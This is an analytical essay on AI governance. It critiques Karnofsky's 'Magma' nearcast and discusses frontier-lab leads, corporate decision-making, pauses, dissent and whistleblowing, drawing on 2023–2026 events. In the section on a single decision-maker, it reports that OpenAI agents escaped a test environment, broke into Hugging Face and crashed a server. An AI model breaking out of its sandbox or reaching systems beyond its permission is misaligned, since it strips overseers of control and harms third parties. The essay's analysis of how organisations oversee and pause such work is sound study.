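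The most worrying of these findings for Magma is the effect of studying a single scenario. Karnofsky's readers see one future in detail and may come to favour measures that suit a careful company with time to spare. The remedy is to work through several futures. Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends this for AI strategy on the grounds that neither AI experts nor forecasters have predicted AI reliably. A planner who considered both Magma's position and one in which three companies were equally advanced might choose measures that work in both.

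### How many assumptions must hold together

Karnofsky's scenario occurs only if five assumptions all hold, so it can be unlikely even if each assumption is likely. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 17% (0.7⁵).

Some of Karnofsky's assumptions support one another, though, so they aren't independent. If transformative AI is only a year off, developers are more likely to be using familiar training methods, and the world is more likely to be familiar. If the first assumption were 70% likely, and each of the others were 90% likely given the earlier ones, the whole scenario would be 46% likely. It could not be more than 70% likely, because a scenario can't be likelier than its least likely part.

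Other assumptions in the scenario may conflict with each other. Companies that can see transformative AI coming have more reason to hurry, which would shorten Magma's lead. Lifland and Siegmann suggested another reason a lead of 6 to 24 months might be unlikely. Companies might cooperate, which would give the leader more than two years, or they might compete and steal one another's secrets, which would leave it less than six months.

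Planners can't avoid this problem by preparing for every combination of assumptions, because there are too many. Convergence Analysis describes a paper on European competition law that considered five features of AI development, such as its speed and the number of developers. These had 486 possible combinations, so the paper assessed each feature separately. Another group listed 14 features, which gave more than 15 million combinations, and used experts' forecasts to reduce them to four scenarios. Four scenarios are few enough to plan for, but they are only as reliable as the forecasts they are based on.

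A better answer to the objection is that a single recommendation rarely depends on every assumption. Fixing security flaws, for instance, doesn't require a lead. The 17% figure also relies on counting each assumption as either true or false, but much of the plan would still work with a lead of five months. It makes more sense to estimate how likely each recommendation's conditions are than how likely the whole scenario is. The objection is then strong against advice that depends on several assumptions at once, but weak against the rest.

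### Scarce attention and trusting readers

Planning for Magma takes time that people could spend on other work. Abdelwahed and his colleagues point out that a typical scenario workshop produces only three to five stories, that repeating it whenever conditions change is impractical, and that organisations that do it regularly tend to have dedicated staff. Few people work on AI strategy, so it matters how else they could use the time. If the same planners could have prepared for a 30% scenario and cut its risk by 3 points, the expected reduction would be 0.9 points before any carry-over. The Magma plan in the invented example yields 0.77 points even if it does no harm.

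Karnofsky thought in 2022 that people were doing too little of this kind of analysis. That is a reasonable defense of a first attempt, since the first plan for a neglected scenario may reveal problems that nobody had noticed. A tenth essay on the same company is likely to add much less, and by then planners might do better to start from another question, such as how much political will there is to reduce the risk.

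Readers can also mistake the scenario for a plan recommended as it stands. Lifland and Siegmann feared this. They said they would regret it if anyone took their essay for a promising way to reduce AI risk significantly, and that they expected many of its strategies to fail. Lifland thought that even a cautious company with at least six months to spare would probably fail. A reader who remembered the list of things for Magma to do but forgot these odds would be far too hopeful.

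A warning at the top of an essay may not prevent this, particularly once other people summarise the essay without it. Attaching conditions to the advice itself would help more. For instance, a company might decide to drop its plan for a 12-month delay if a rival matched its best model within three months. The company would then have to keep checking whether it is still in the scenario it planned for.

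### The assumptions of 2022 in December 2026

Four years is long enough to make that check on Karnofsky's own assumptions.

| Assumption in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One company is in front | Failed: Anthropic and OpenAI are about level |
| Transformative AI is about a year away, and the leader has good reason to know it | Too early to tell |
| The leader can safely delay by 6 to 24 months | Failed against American rivals; doubtful against Chinese ones |
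| Developers train AI by trial and error and understand little of its inner workings | Largely held |
| The rest of the world has changed little | Held by Karnofsky's own criteria |

Long leads still occurred for a while after he wrote. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed 17 times. The median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, and the longest just over three months.

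Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) noted that by late November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score, about 174. Google was close behind. A month earlier, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had described Google's Gemini model as the closest to the frontier since February. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported that Google took first place on a separate index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, at the end of October. Anthropic passed it about two weeks later.

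There may not be a single leader at any given moment. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found OpenAI's model ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. Software engineering probably matters more for automating AI research, but a company that led in one skill and trailed in the other would have trouble saying how long it could wait.

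The gap between American and Chinese models is larger. It overlaps with the gap between proprietary models and "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Estimates vary with the method:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.
- The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.
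- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate of three to six months for open-weight models from September 2026, and suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in early December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

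An American company whose only rivals were Chinese might therefore just reach Karnofsky's six-month minimum, or might miss it by half.

All these figures compare released models, and a developer may have something much better in private. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks by Anthropic's own figures, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Amodei later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons, according to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. R&D World suggested that a shortage of computing power probably also contributed.

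The Mythos episode supports the general assumption that a leading company can sometimes choose to wait. It gives less support to the assumed length of the wait, because four months is below Karnofsky's minimum and OpenAI was close behind for much of that time, at least in cybersecurity. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that a newer version of Mythos had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but that both models were ahead of the trend the AI Security Institute had measured.

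Magma's lead could also depend on its rivals holding back. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly backed an essay in which Amodei called for slower progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the companies still kept launching products in early October. American developers and policymakers also feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Public support for restraint has not yet given any company a dependable six-month lead.

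The hardest assumption to check is that transformative AI is a year away. International Business Times reports that Anthropic's published timeline puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, in early 2027. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organisation METR concluded in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than influential forecasts had projected, and that the difference is growing.

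These findings can all be true, since a model may improve rapidly on tidy tests and more slowly at messy work. But they weaken the claim that a company's leaders would have good grounds for judging how close they were to transformative AI. If the tests are becoming less informative, a real company in Magma's position might be a year away without realising it, or might hurry because it wrongly believed it was that close.

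The remaining assumptions have held up better. Developers still train models largely by trial and error, although more of the feedback now comes from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly, and less from people's approval. AI has not fully automated science or pushed economic growth above 30% a year. It has become a very large business, but Karnofsky had allowed for substantial economic effects. Parekh put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, and Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

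Someone writing a new nearcast now could therefore keep much of what Karnofsky assumed about the technology. They would need to change the company's starting position, placing it level with one rival and a few weeks ahead of another, and then rework much of the advice about when to deploy.

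## Whether a company can be treated as one decision-maker

A scenario could include all those changes to the starting position and still describe the company as if it were one person. In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma believes that it is close to transformative AI, worries about its rivals and decides how long to wait. This shorthand is usually harmless, but a plan that depends on "Magma decides to delay" assumes that the people at Magma agree about the danger and the lead, that they rank safety, money and staying ahead in the same order, and that whoever makes the decision has the power to carry it out.

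A company can lack a shared estimate of the risk, agreement on how much risk to accept, or the ability to carry out its decisions. Its safety researchers and sales staff might all want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about whether a new system could cause one. They might agree that the risk is 2% but disagree about whether to accept it. Or the directors might vote unanimously to stop work on the system, but the staff might continue anyway.

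### Three explanations of the same delay

The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, noticed the same shorthand in writing about foreign policy. Most analysts explained a government's action by finding a goal that made it a reasonable choice. Allison called this the rational policy model, which treats a nation as having one set of goals, one set of perceived options and one estimate of each option's consequences. He thought the model useful for many purposes but added two others.

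He explained the difference with a game of chess. A spectator who could see only the moves would assume that one person was making them in order to win. After several games, the spectator might suspect that separate organizations each controlled a few pieces and moved them by a fixed routine, or that several players with different aims were bargaining over every move.

In Allison's organizational process model, a government's actions are the outputs of large organizations following their routines, and leaders choose among the options these organizations give them. During the missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy asked the Air Force whether a limited strike could destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A general told him the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90% success. According to Allison, the Air Force had never studied a limited strike in detail, because its planners had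 classed the missiles as mobile and concluded that only extensive bombing would work. Civilian experts later found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days. By the time the limited strike became a real option, Kennedy had already chosen a blockade.

Allison's third model, bureaucratic politics, explains an action as the result of bargaining among people with different responsibilities. The result may be something none of them wanted.

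Suppose Magma announces a six-month delay and then releases its system after two months. An analyst using the rational policy model would look for something that changed the company's calculation, such as a rival catching up. On the organizational process model, the explanation might be that the testing team's standard checks take two months, and the release procedure started as usual when they were finished. Other teams might have kept making the system more powerful during those two months because nobody had changed their instructions. On the bureaucratic politics model, the head of safety might have wanted a year's delay and the head of research none, and they settled on two months with a release to selected customers.

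These differences also affect how rivals interpret Magma's behaviour. If training continues for a week after Magma announces a pause, a rival that thinks of Magma as one person may conclude that the announcement was a lie, when a slow internal routine caused the delay.

Events at OpenAI in mid-2026 are hard to explain as the choices of a single decision-maker. In July the company disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following chronology comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. In May, one team noticed AI agents that should have been isolated exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal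 server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. One person who knew all of this might well have stopped the tests. To staff who each knew only part of it, the same events could look like separate problems, each of which somebody dealt with. But senior staff may have known more than the public record shows and misjudged the risk.

In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein argued that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis neither explained it nor resolved some of the original conceptual problems. Almost any outcome is also easy to explain as routine or bargaining once it has happened, so Allison's models can't show in advance that Magma's delay would fail. They are more useful for raising questions about how the delay would work.

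### Three reviewers who are each consistent

A company can have trouble reaching a consistent decision even if its people share the same goals and it always carries out what it decides. Suppose Magma will release a system only if both its testing and its security are adequate, and three reviewers vote.

| | Testing adequate? | Security adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
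| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No reviewer has made a mistake in logic, but if Magma adopts the majority's answer to every question, it holds that the system has met both conditions for release and that the system should not be released. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, which first drew attention in legal scholarship about courts with several judges.

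The problem also affects procedures other than majority voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) considered procedures that accept any combination of rational individual views, give every member equal weight and settle every question in the same way. They proved that no such procedure can guarantee a set of collective judgments that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

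Magma can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. The reviewers could vote only on testing and security and let the decision follow from the answers, in which case Magma would release the system. If they voted only on release, Magma would not release it. Magma could also let one person decide, or it could require unanimity. Under unanimity, the three reviewers would have no collective view on anything, so Magma would need a rule for what to do when they disagree.

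In this example, voting directly on release is the cautious procedure, but a direct vote can be the less cautious one when the question is whether to delay. Suppose Magma will delay only if the system is dangerous and the company's lead is long enough for a delay to help. With the same pattern of votes, two of the three reviewers think the system is dangerous and two think the lead is long enough, but only one thinks both, so two oppose a delay. A direct vote would then release the system, while voting on each condition would delay it. The person who words the question could therefore decide the outcome.

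When a decision depends on three conditions, a group that votes on each one separately can approve something that every member opposes. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each thinks a different one of the three conditions for the purchase is unmet, so every condition has a majority and nobody supports the purchase. Similarly, if Magma required adequate testing, security and monitoring, reviewers who voted on each condition separately could release a system that all of them wanted to keep back.

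Contradictions can also build up over time. A board might vote in January to keep up with the company's rivals and in June to spend six months testing every new system. If rivals then release something better every two months, the company can't do both.

The dilemma does not arise if an odd number of reviewers vote by majority and can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side of all those who answer no. The results are then consistent. Reviewers who differ only in how cautious they are might come close to this, but specialists who each find a different fault do not, and a company has good reasons to want specialists reviewing a dangerous system.

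### Being ready to stop

Once the reviewers agree that a system is unsafe, somebody still has to stop the project. Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, considered this problem in his March 2023 essay *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*. The essay is about plans in which a company uses weak AI to help align stronger AI, increases the AI's power in careful steps, and pauses if the next step looks too dangerous. Karnofsky's plan for Magma is similar. Arnold assumed for the sake of argument that the technical part could work, but he thought that everyone with power over the project, including engineers who could take their ideas to another company, would have to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

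He expected difficulty for several reasons. The signs of danger may be subtle, and people are slow to notice things that would force them to abandon a major plan. Employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around slow procedures, especially if earlier safety rules wasted their time. During a pause, managers have to find other work for their researchers just when they need time to think, and researchers left to themselves may go on making the system more capable. Staff who expect a pause to cost them their jobs may resist preparing for one, and those who disagree with it can leave for a less careful company.

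Arnold compared AI companies with organizations that rarely have accidents despite doing dangerous work, such as nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers. He found few other examples. One American hospital group reported a large fall in serious accidents, but only after eight years of effort, and Arnold was not sure he believed the report. Someone who had worked in a biology laboratory told him staff there generally did as little for safety as they could get away with.

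This is thin evidence, and Arnold acknowledged that he might not persuade people with different experience of running organizations. But the mechanisms he describes are familiar from ordinary workplaces, though it is unclear how strong they would be in a company whose staff took the danger seriously. His main advice to new companies was to stay small until they had a good safety culture and a plan for preserving it. Magma would struggle to follow that advice while also trying to stay ahead of everyone else.

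A defender could reply that Karnofsky has already dealt with this by assuming that Magma is a good actor, since a company that tried to stop and couldn't would not qualify. The scenario is then consistent, but a company would need years of organizational work to become a good actor in this sense, and the plan doesn't describe that work.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known test of who controls an AI company came on Friday, November 17, when OpenAI's nonprofit board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The test had little to do with any particular model. The board controlled OpenAI's commercial business and had a duty to benefit humanity. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars without getting a board seat, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

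Some of the reasons came out in May 2026, when several of those involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors, cited a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, said that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company. If Murati's account is accurate, OpenAI's executives were working from different beliefs.

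By Monday night, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and investors were supporting their demands, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. It said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees in a new subsidiary under Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that OpenAI's governance had to change, as BBC's *OpenAI staff demand board resign over Sam Altman sacking* reported. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, also signed the letter, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

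Altman returned five days after his removal. Bret Taylor, whom the letter had suggested as a director, became chair of a new board.

The old board had the formal authority to remove its chief executive but could not make the removal last. The signatories complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission". A director could sincerely believe humanity would be better off without a reckless AI company, but nearly all of the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit board above them.

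A decision to delay a dangerous model might have gone better than the dismissal of one executive. The directors had given employees little explanation for the dismissal, but a board with alarming test results could show them the evidence. The delay might also have gone worse, because a long pause would interrupt far more people's work.

About 97% of OpenAI's employees took the same side in the episode, against the people who had the legal right to decide, so it does not show that a company is always too divided to act. Anyone applying the Magma scenario to a real company has to say whose caution matters, because a cautious board is not enough if the staff will quit to follow a less cautious chief executive.

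### What has changed at OpenAI

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit kept control of a new commercial company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

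The two boards still consist largely of the same people. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit board and the committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from the following month, counts only two such directors out of 11.

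The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain. But Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had any dedicated staff. Without staff, they depend on OpenAI's teams to tell them what is dangerous and what they could do about it, much as Kennedy depended on the Air Force.

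OpenAI has also shown that it can stop some of its work. In August 2026, it slowed development of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, as its safety framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first such commitment by a leading developer over cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks and said new security controls would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company kept a large training run on hold until August 28, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

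This is better evidence of unity than anything from 2023, since a written rule led to a pause. But the pause was short, and management announced it. Nobody has yet seen the committee stop a project that management and most of the staff wanted to continue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, also describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for applying the safety framework, which the company denies.

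### The procedures a plan would need

We can speak of a company's decisions even when people inside it disagree, just as a court gives one ruling even though its judges often disagree. In *Collective Wisdom*, Christian List holds that a group can count as an agent if it has an organizational structure for forming collective judgments, such as a voting procedure. A company can have such a structure, unlike a crowd of pedestrians. On this view, "Magma decides" is acceptable shorthand as long as Magma's procedures produce consistent decisions.

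This is a good reply to the view that only individuals can make decisions. It supports Karnofsky's plan less, because a company can be consistently reckless, and because forming a judgment is different from acting on it. The plan would have to specify the procedures that are left out when a company is described as a single decision-maker.

A plan for a delay would first have to name who can stop a project and who can restart it. If the head of safety can order a pause and the chief executive can end it the next morning, the chief executive makes the decision. The plan should also state whether reviewers vote on the conditions or on the release itself, and what happens if they can't agree. If the default is not to release, those who want to go ahead have a reason to resolve the disagreement. Employees who notice something odd also need a way to reach the person who can stop the project, without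 first proving that what they saw is serious.

Someone also has to check that the work has stopped. During the missile crisis, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its blockade closer to Cuba to give Soviet leaders more time to think. Allison inferred from one intercepted ship's reported position that the Navy had probably stayed on its original line, though he admitted his account was partly speculative. Magma's directors could ask for records of computer use during a pause instead of taking the word of the teams they had told to stop.

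Practice would help if Allison is right that large organizations reliably do only what they have rehearsed. Magma could hold short pauses before it needs a long one, to learn which teams keep working and which have nothing to do. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, made a related point when she testified about a model that had not gone through the company's safety board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model was very dangerous, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents while the stakes were lower.

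The procedure for a mass walkout is the hardest to write. Magma could tell employees when they join what would trigger a pause, and guarantee their pay during it. It could not easily ask rivals to promise not to hire its employees, because such agreements can break competition law.

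## Employees who disagree

Mass walkouts are rare, and employees who think their company is taking too much risk more often object individually. Karnofsky's scenario leaves these employees out. If Magma, the company in the scenario, is treated as one person, disagreement within it can only be represented as doubt, like that of someone half convinced that a system is dangerous.

In a real company, employees who disagree can tell leaders things they don't know. An engineer who reads an AI system's logs may know something that the chief executive doesn't, and if she keeps quiet, the company will misjudge the risk however careful its leaders are. Disagreement also restrains those leaders, because a chief executive who expects the safety team to object or resign has a reason to propose something milder. Employees might also warn outsiders that their leaders' judgment has slipped, which the leaders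 themselves are unlikely to do.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of these choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. The possibility of exit also makes voice more effective, because managers listen more closely to someone who might leave.

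But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries, and the railways could survive without their money. An AI company that loses its most worried employees may similarly lose the people most likely to object next time.

Hirschman also saw that people can't always escape a problem by leaving. Someone who stops buying an unreliable car escapes its faults, but a researcher who leaves Magma still lives in the world its AI may endanger. She may stay because she fears the company would be worse without her. Hirschman thought this reasoning could make people most reluctant to leave when an organization was doing the most harm.

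Leaving an AI company can be expensive. Companies often pay staff partly in equity that "vests", or becomes theirs, only after a set time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave up all his equity by leaving two months before any of it vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Staff may also lose equity that has already vested. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

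Confidentiality duties make it harder for employees to voice disagreement. A researcher often can't explain why a model is dangerous without revealing trade secrets or flaws that an attacker could use. Karnofsky's plan would make this worse, because he wants Magma to tighten its security and share information selectively. These precautions are sensible, but they also make it easier for managers to treat a warning as a leak.

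The fear of helping a less careful rival discourages employees from resigning or speaking out. A resignation may slow down the company they trust most, and a public warning may drive away its customers. Coxon thought Anthropic's leaders reasoned similarly about the whole company. They believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", he wrote in a post quoted by Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). The employee faces inaction risk on the scale of a single job, and the fear is sometimes justified. But employees at any company can reason this way if they think its competitors are worse, and they may not be good judges of that. Coxon told Axios that he had sensed what was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

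### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how people could supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power.

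Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", and wrote with its president, Greg Brockman, that nobody had a proven playbook for the path to very powerful AI. Both replies appear in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team the same week and said it was integrating the group more deeply into the rest of its research.

Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. The company had dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Four of the eight appear not to have signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. The threat of a mass exit helped defeat the board then, but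 these eight departures had no comparable effect.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details. Readers needed details to judge the warning, but the signatories had said they were not free to give them.

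### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that the "world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". But he was proud of his work at Anthropic, and he planned to study poetry. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* includes no reply from Anthropic, and Sharma's remarks there don't identify any decision the company could have defended.

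On September 8, Coxon more directly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies, but only four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about corners it might cut later under pressure. His resignation is therefore evidence of what an insider expected, not of misconduct he had witnessed.

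*Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Some of its staff did respond, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and wrote that Coxon was correct. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

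Hubinger spoke out but stayed at Anthropic, and it counts in the company's favour that a senior employee felt able to write this in public. It also shows that Coxon and some of the colleagues he left behind agreed about the danger but differed over whether to keep working there. Better test results might not settle that kind of disagreement.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about a million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference largely to timing, because public opposition to data centres had grown sharply during 2026. He notes that a widely repeated warning seems more plausible whether or not it is true. Sharma had led a team at Anthropic, while Coxon had only just joined, so audience size was a poor guide to how much each man knew about the company.

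Employees can also object to the race without objecting to their own leaders. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The term "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Around October 1, 2026, the company dismissed her and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Two of the three had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that examined the incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the reasons the researchers say they were given.

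| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had needed access for earlier work and could not get the IT staff to remove it |

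Korbak believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They worried that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

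OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes their statement that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that the industry must preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and wrote that OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. The company told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its rules more than once, but it did not publish the evidence.

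Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Employees whose job is to talk to outside evaluators handle sensitive information more often than their colleagues, so they have more chances to break the rules about it. Even if OpenAI enforced those rules fairly, the penalties would fall disproportionately on the employees best placed to warn outsiders. Other employees' willingness to speak depends on what they believe happened, and they have to guess because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details.

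### How departures change the staff who remain

Suppose Magma has 100 employees, of whom 30 are more cautious than the rest. If 15 of the 30 leave, the cautious share falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of 85). If Magma then hires 15 replacements, of whom three are cautious, the share is still 18%.

The effect on small groups can be larger. If Magma picks five employees at random to review a new system, the chance that none of them is cautious is about 16% before the departures and about 37% afterwards, when 85 employees remain. The company would also look more united, although nobody had changed their mind. If a later staff survey showed strong support for the leadership, that would partly be a result of the departures.

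The people who leave may make another company more careful. If the 15 all joined a rival that also had 30 cautious employees out of 100, the rival's share would rise to 39%. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when its founders quit OpenAI to start a company they presented as more focused on safety. Whether such moves reduce overall risk depends partly on which company builds the most dangerous systems first. A scenario about Magma alone would show the caution it gained from new recruits without showing their old employer's loss.

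Employees also leave for money, family or boredom, and those keenest on speed may leave a company that delays too often. The share of cautious employees falls only if they leave at a higher rate than the others and the company doesn't replace them with similar people.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has protected whistleblowers since January 1, 2026. It forbids developers of these models to silence or punish certain employees who report a violation of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires large developers to provide an anonymous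 internal channel for reports and to update the employee every month on their response.

If an employee sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule helps her because employers usually give another reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

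The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the threshold for harm is too high and that the law doesn't specify back pay or compensation. She also reads the law as requiring more than a good-faith concern. It does require "reasonable cause to believe", but employees don't have to prove that a catastrophe would happen.

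Employees can report rule-breaking regardless of how much harm it might cause. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a covered employee can report a violation of a framework without arguing that 50 people might die. Employees therefore have a reason to want specific frameworks, since it is hard to show that a company has violated a vague one.

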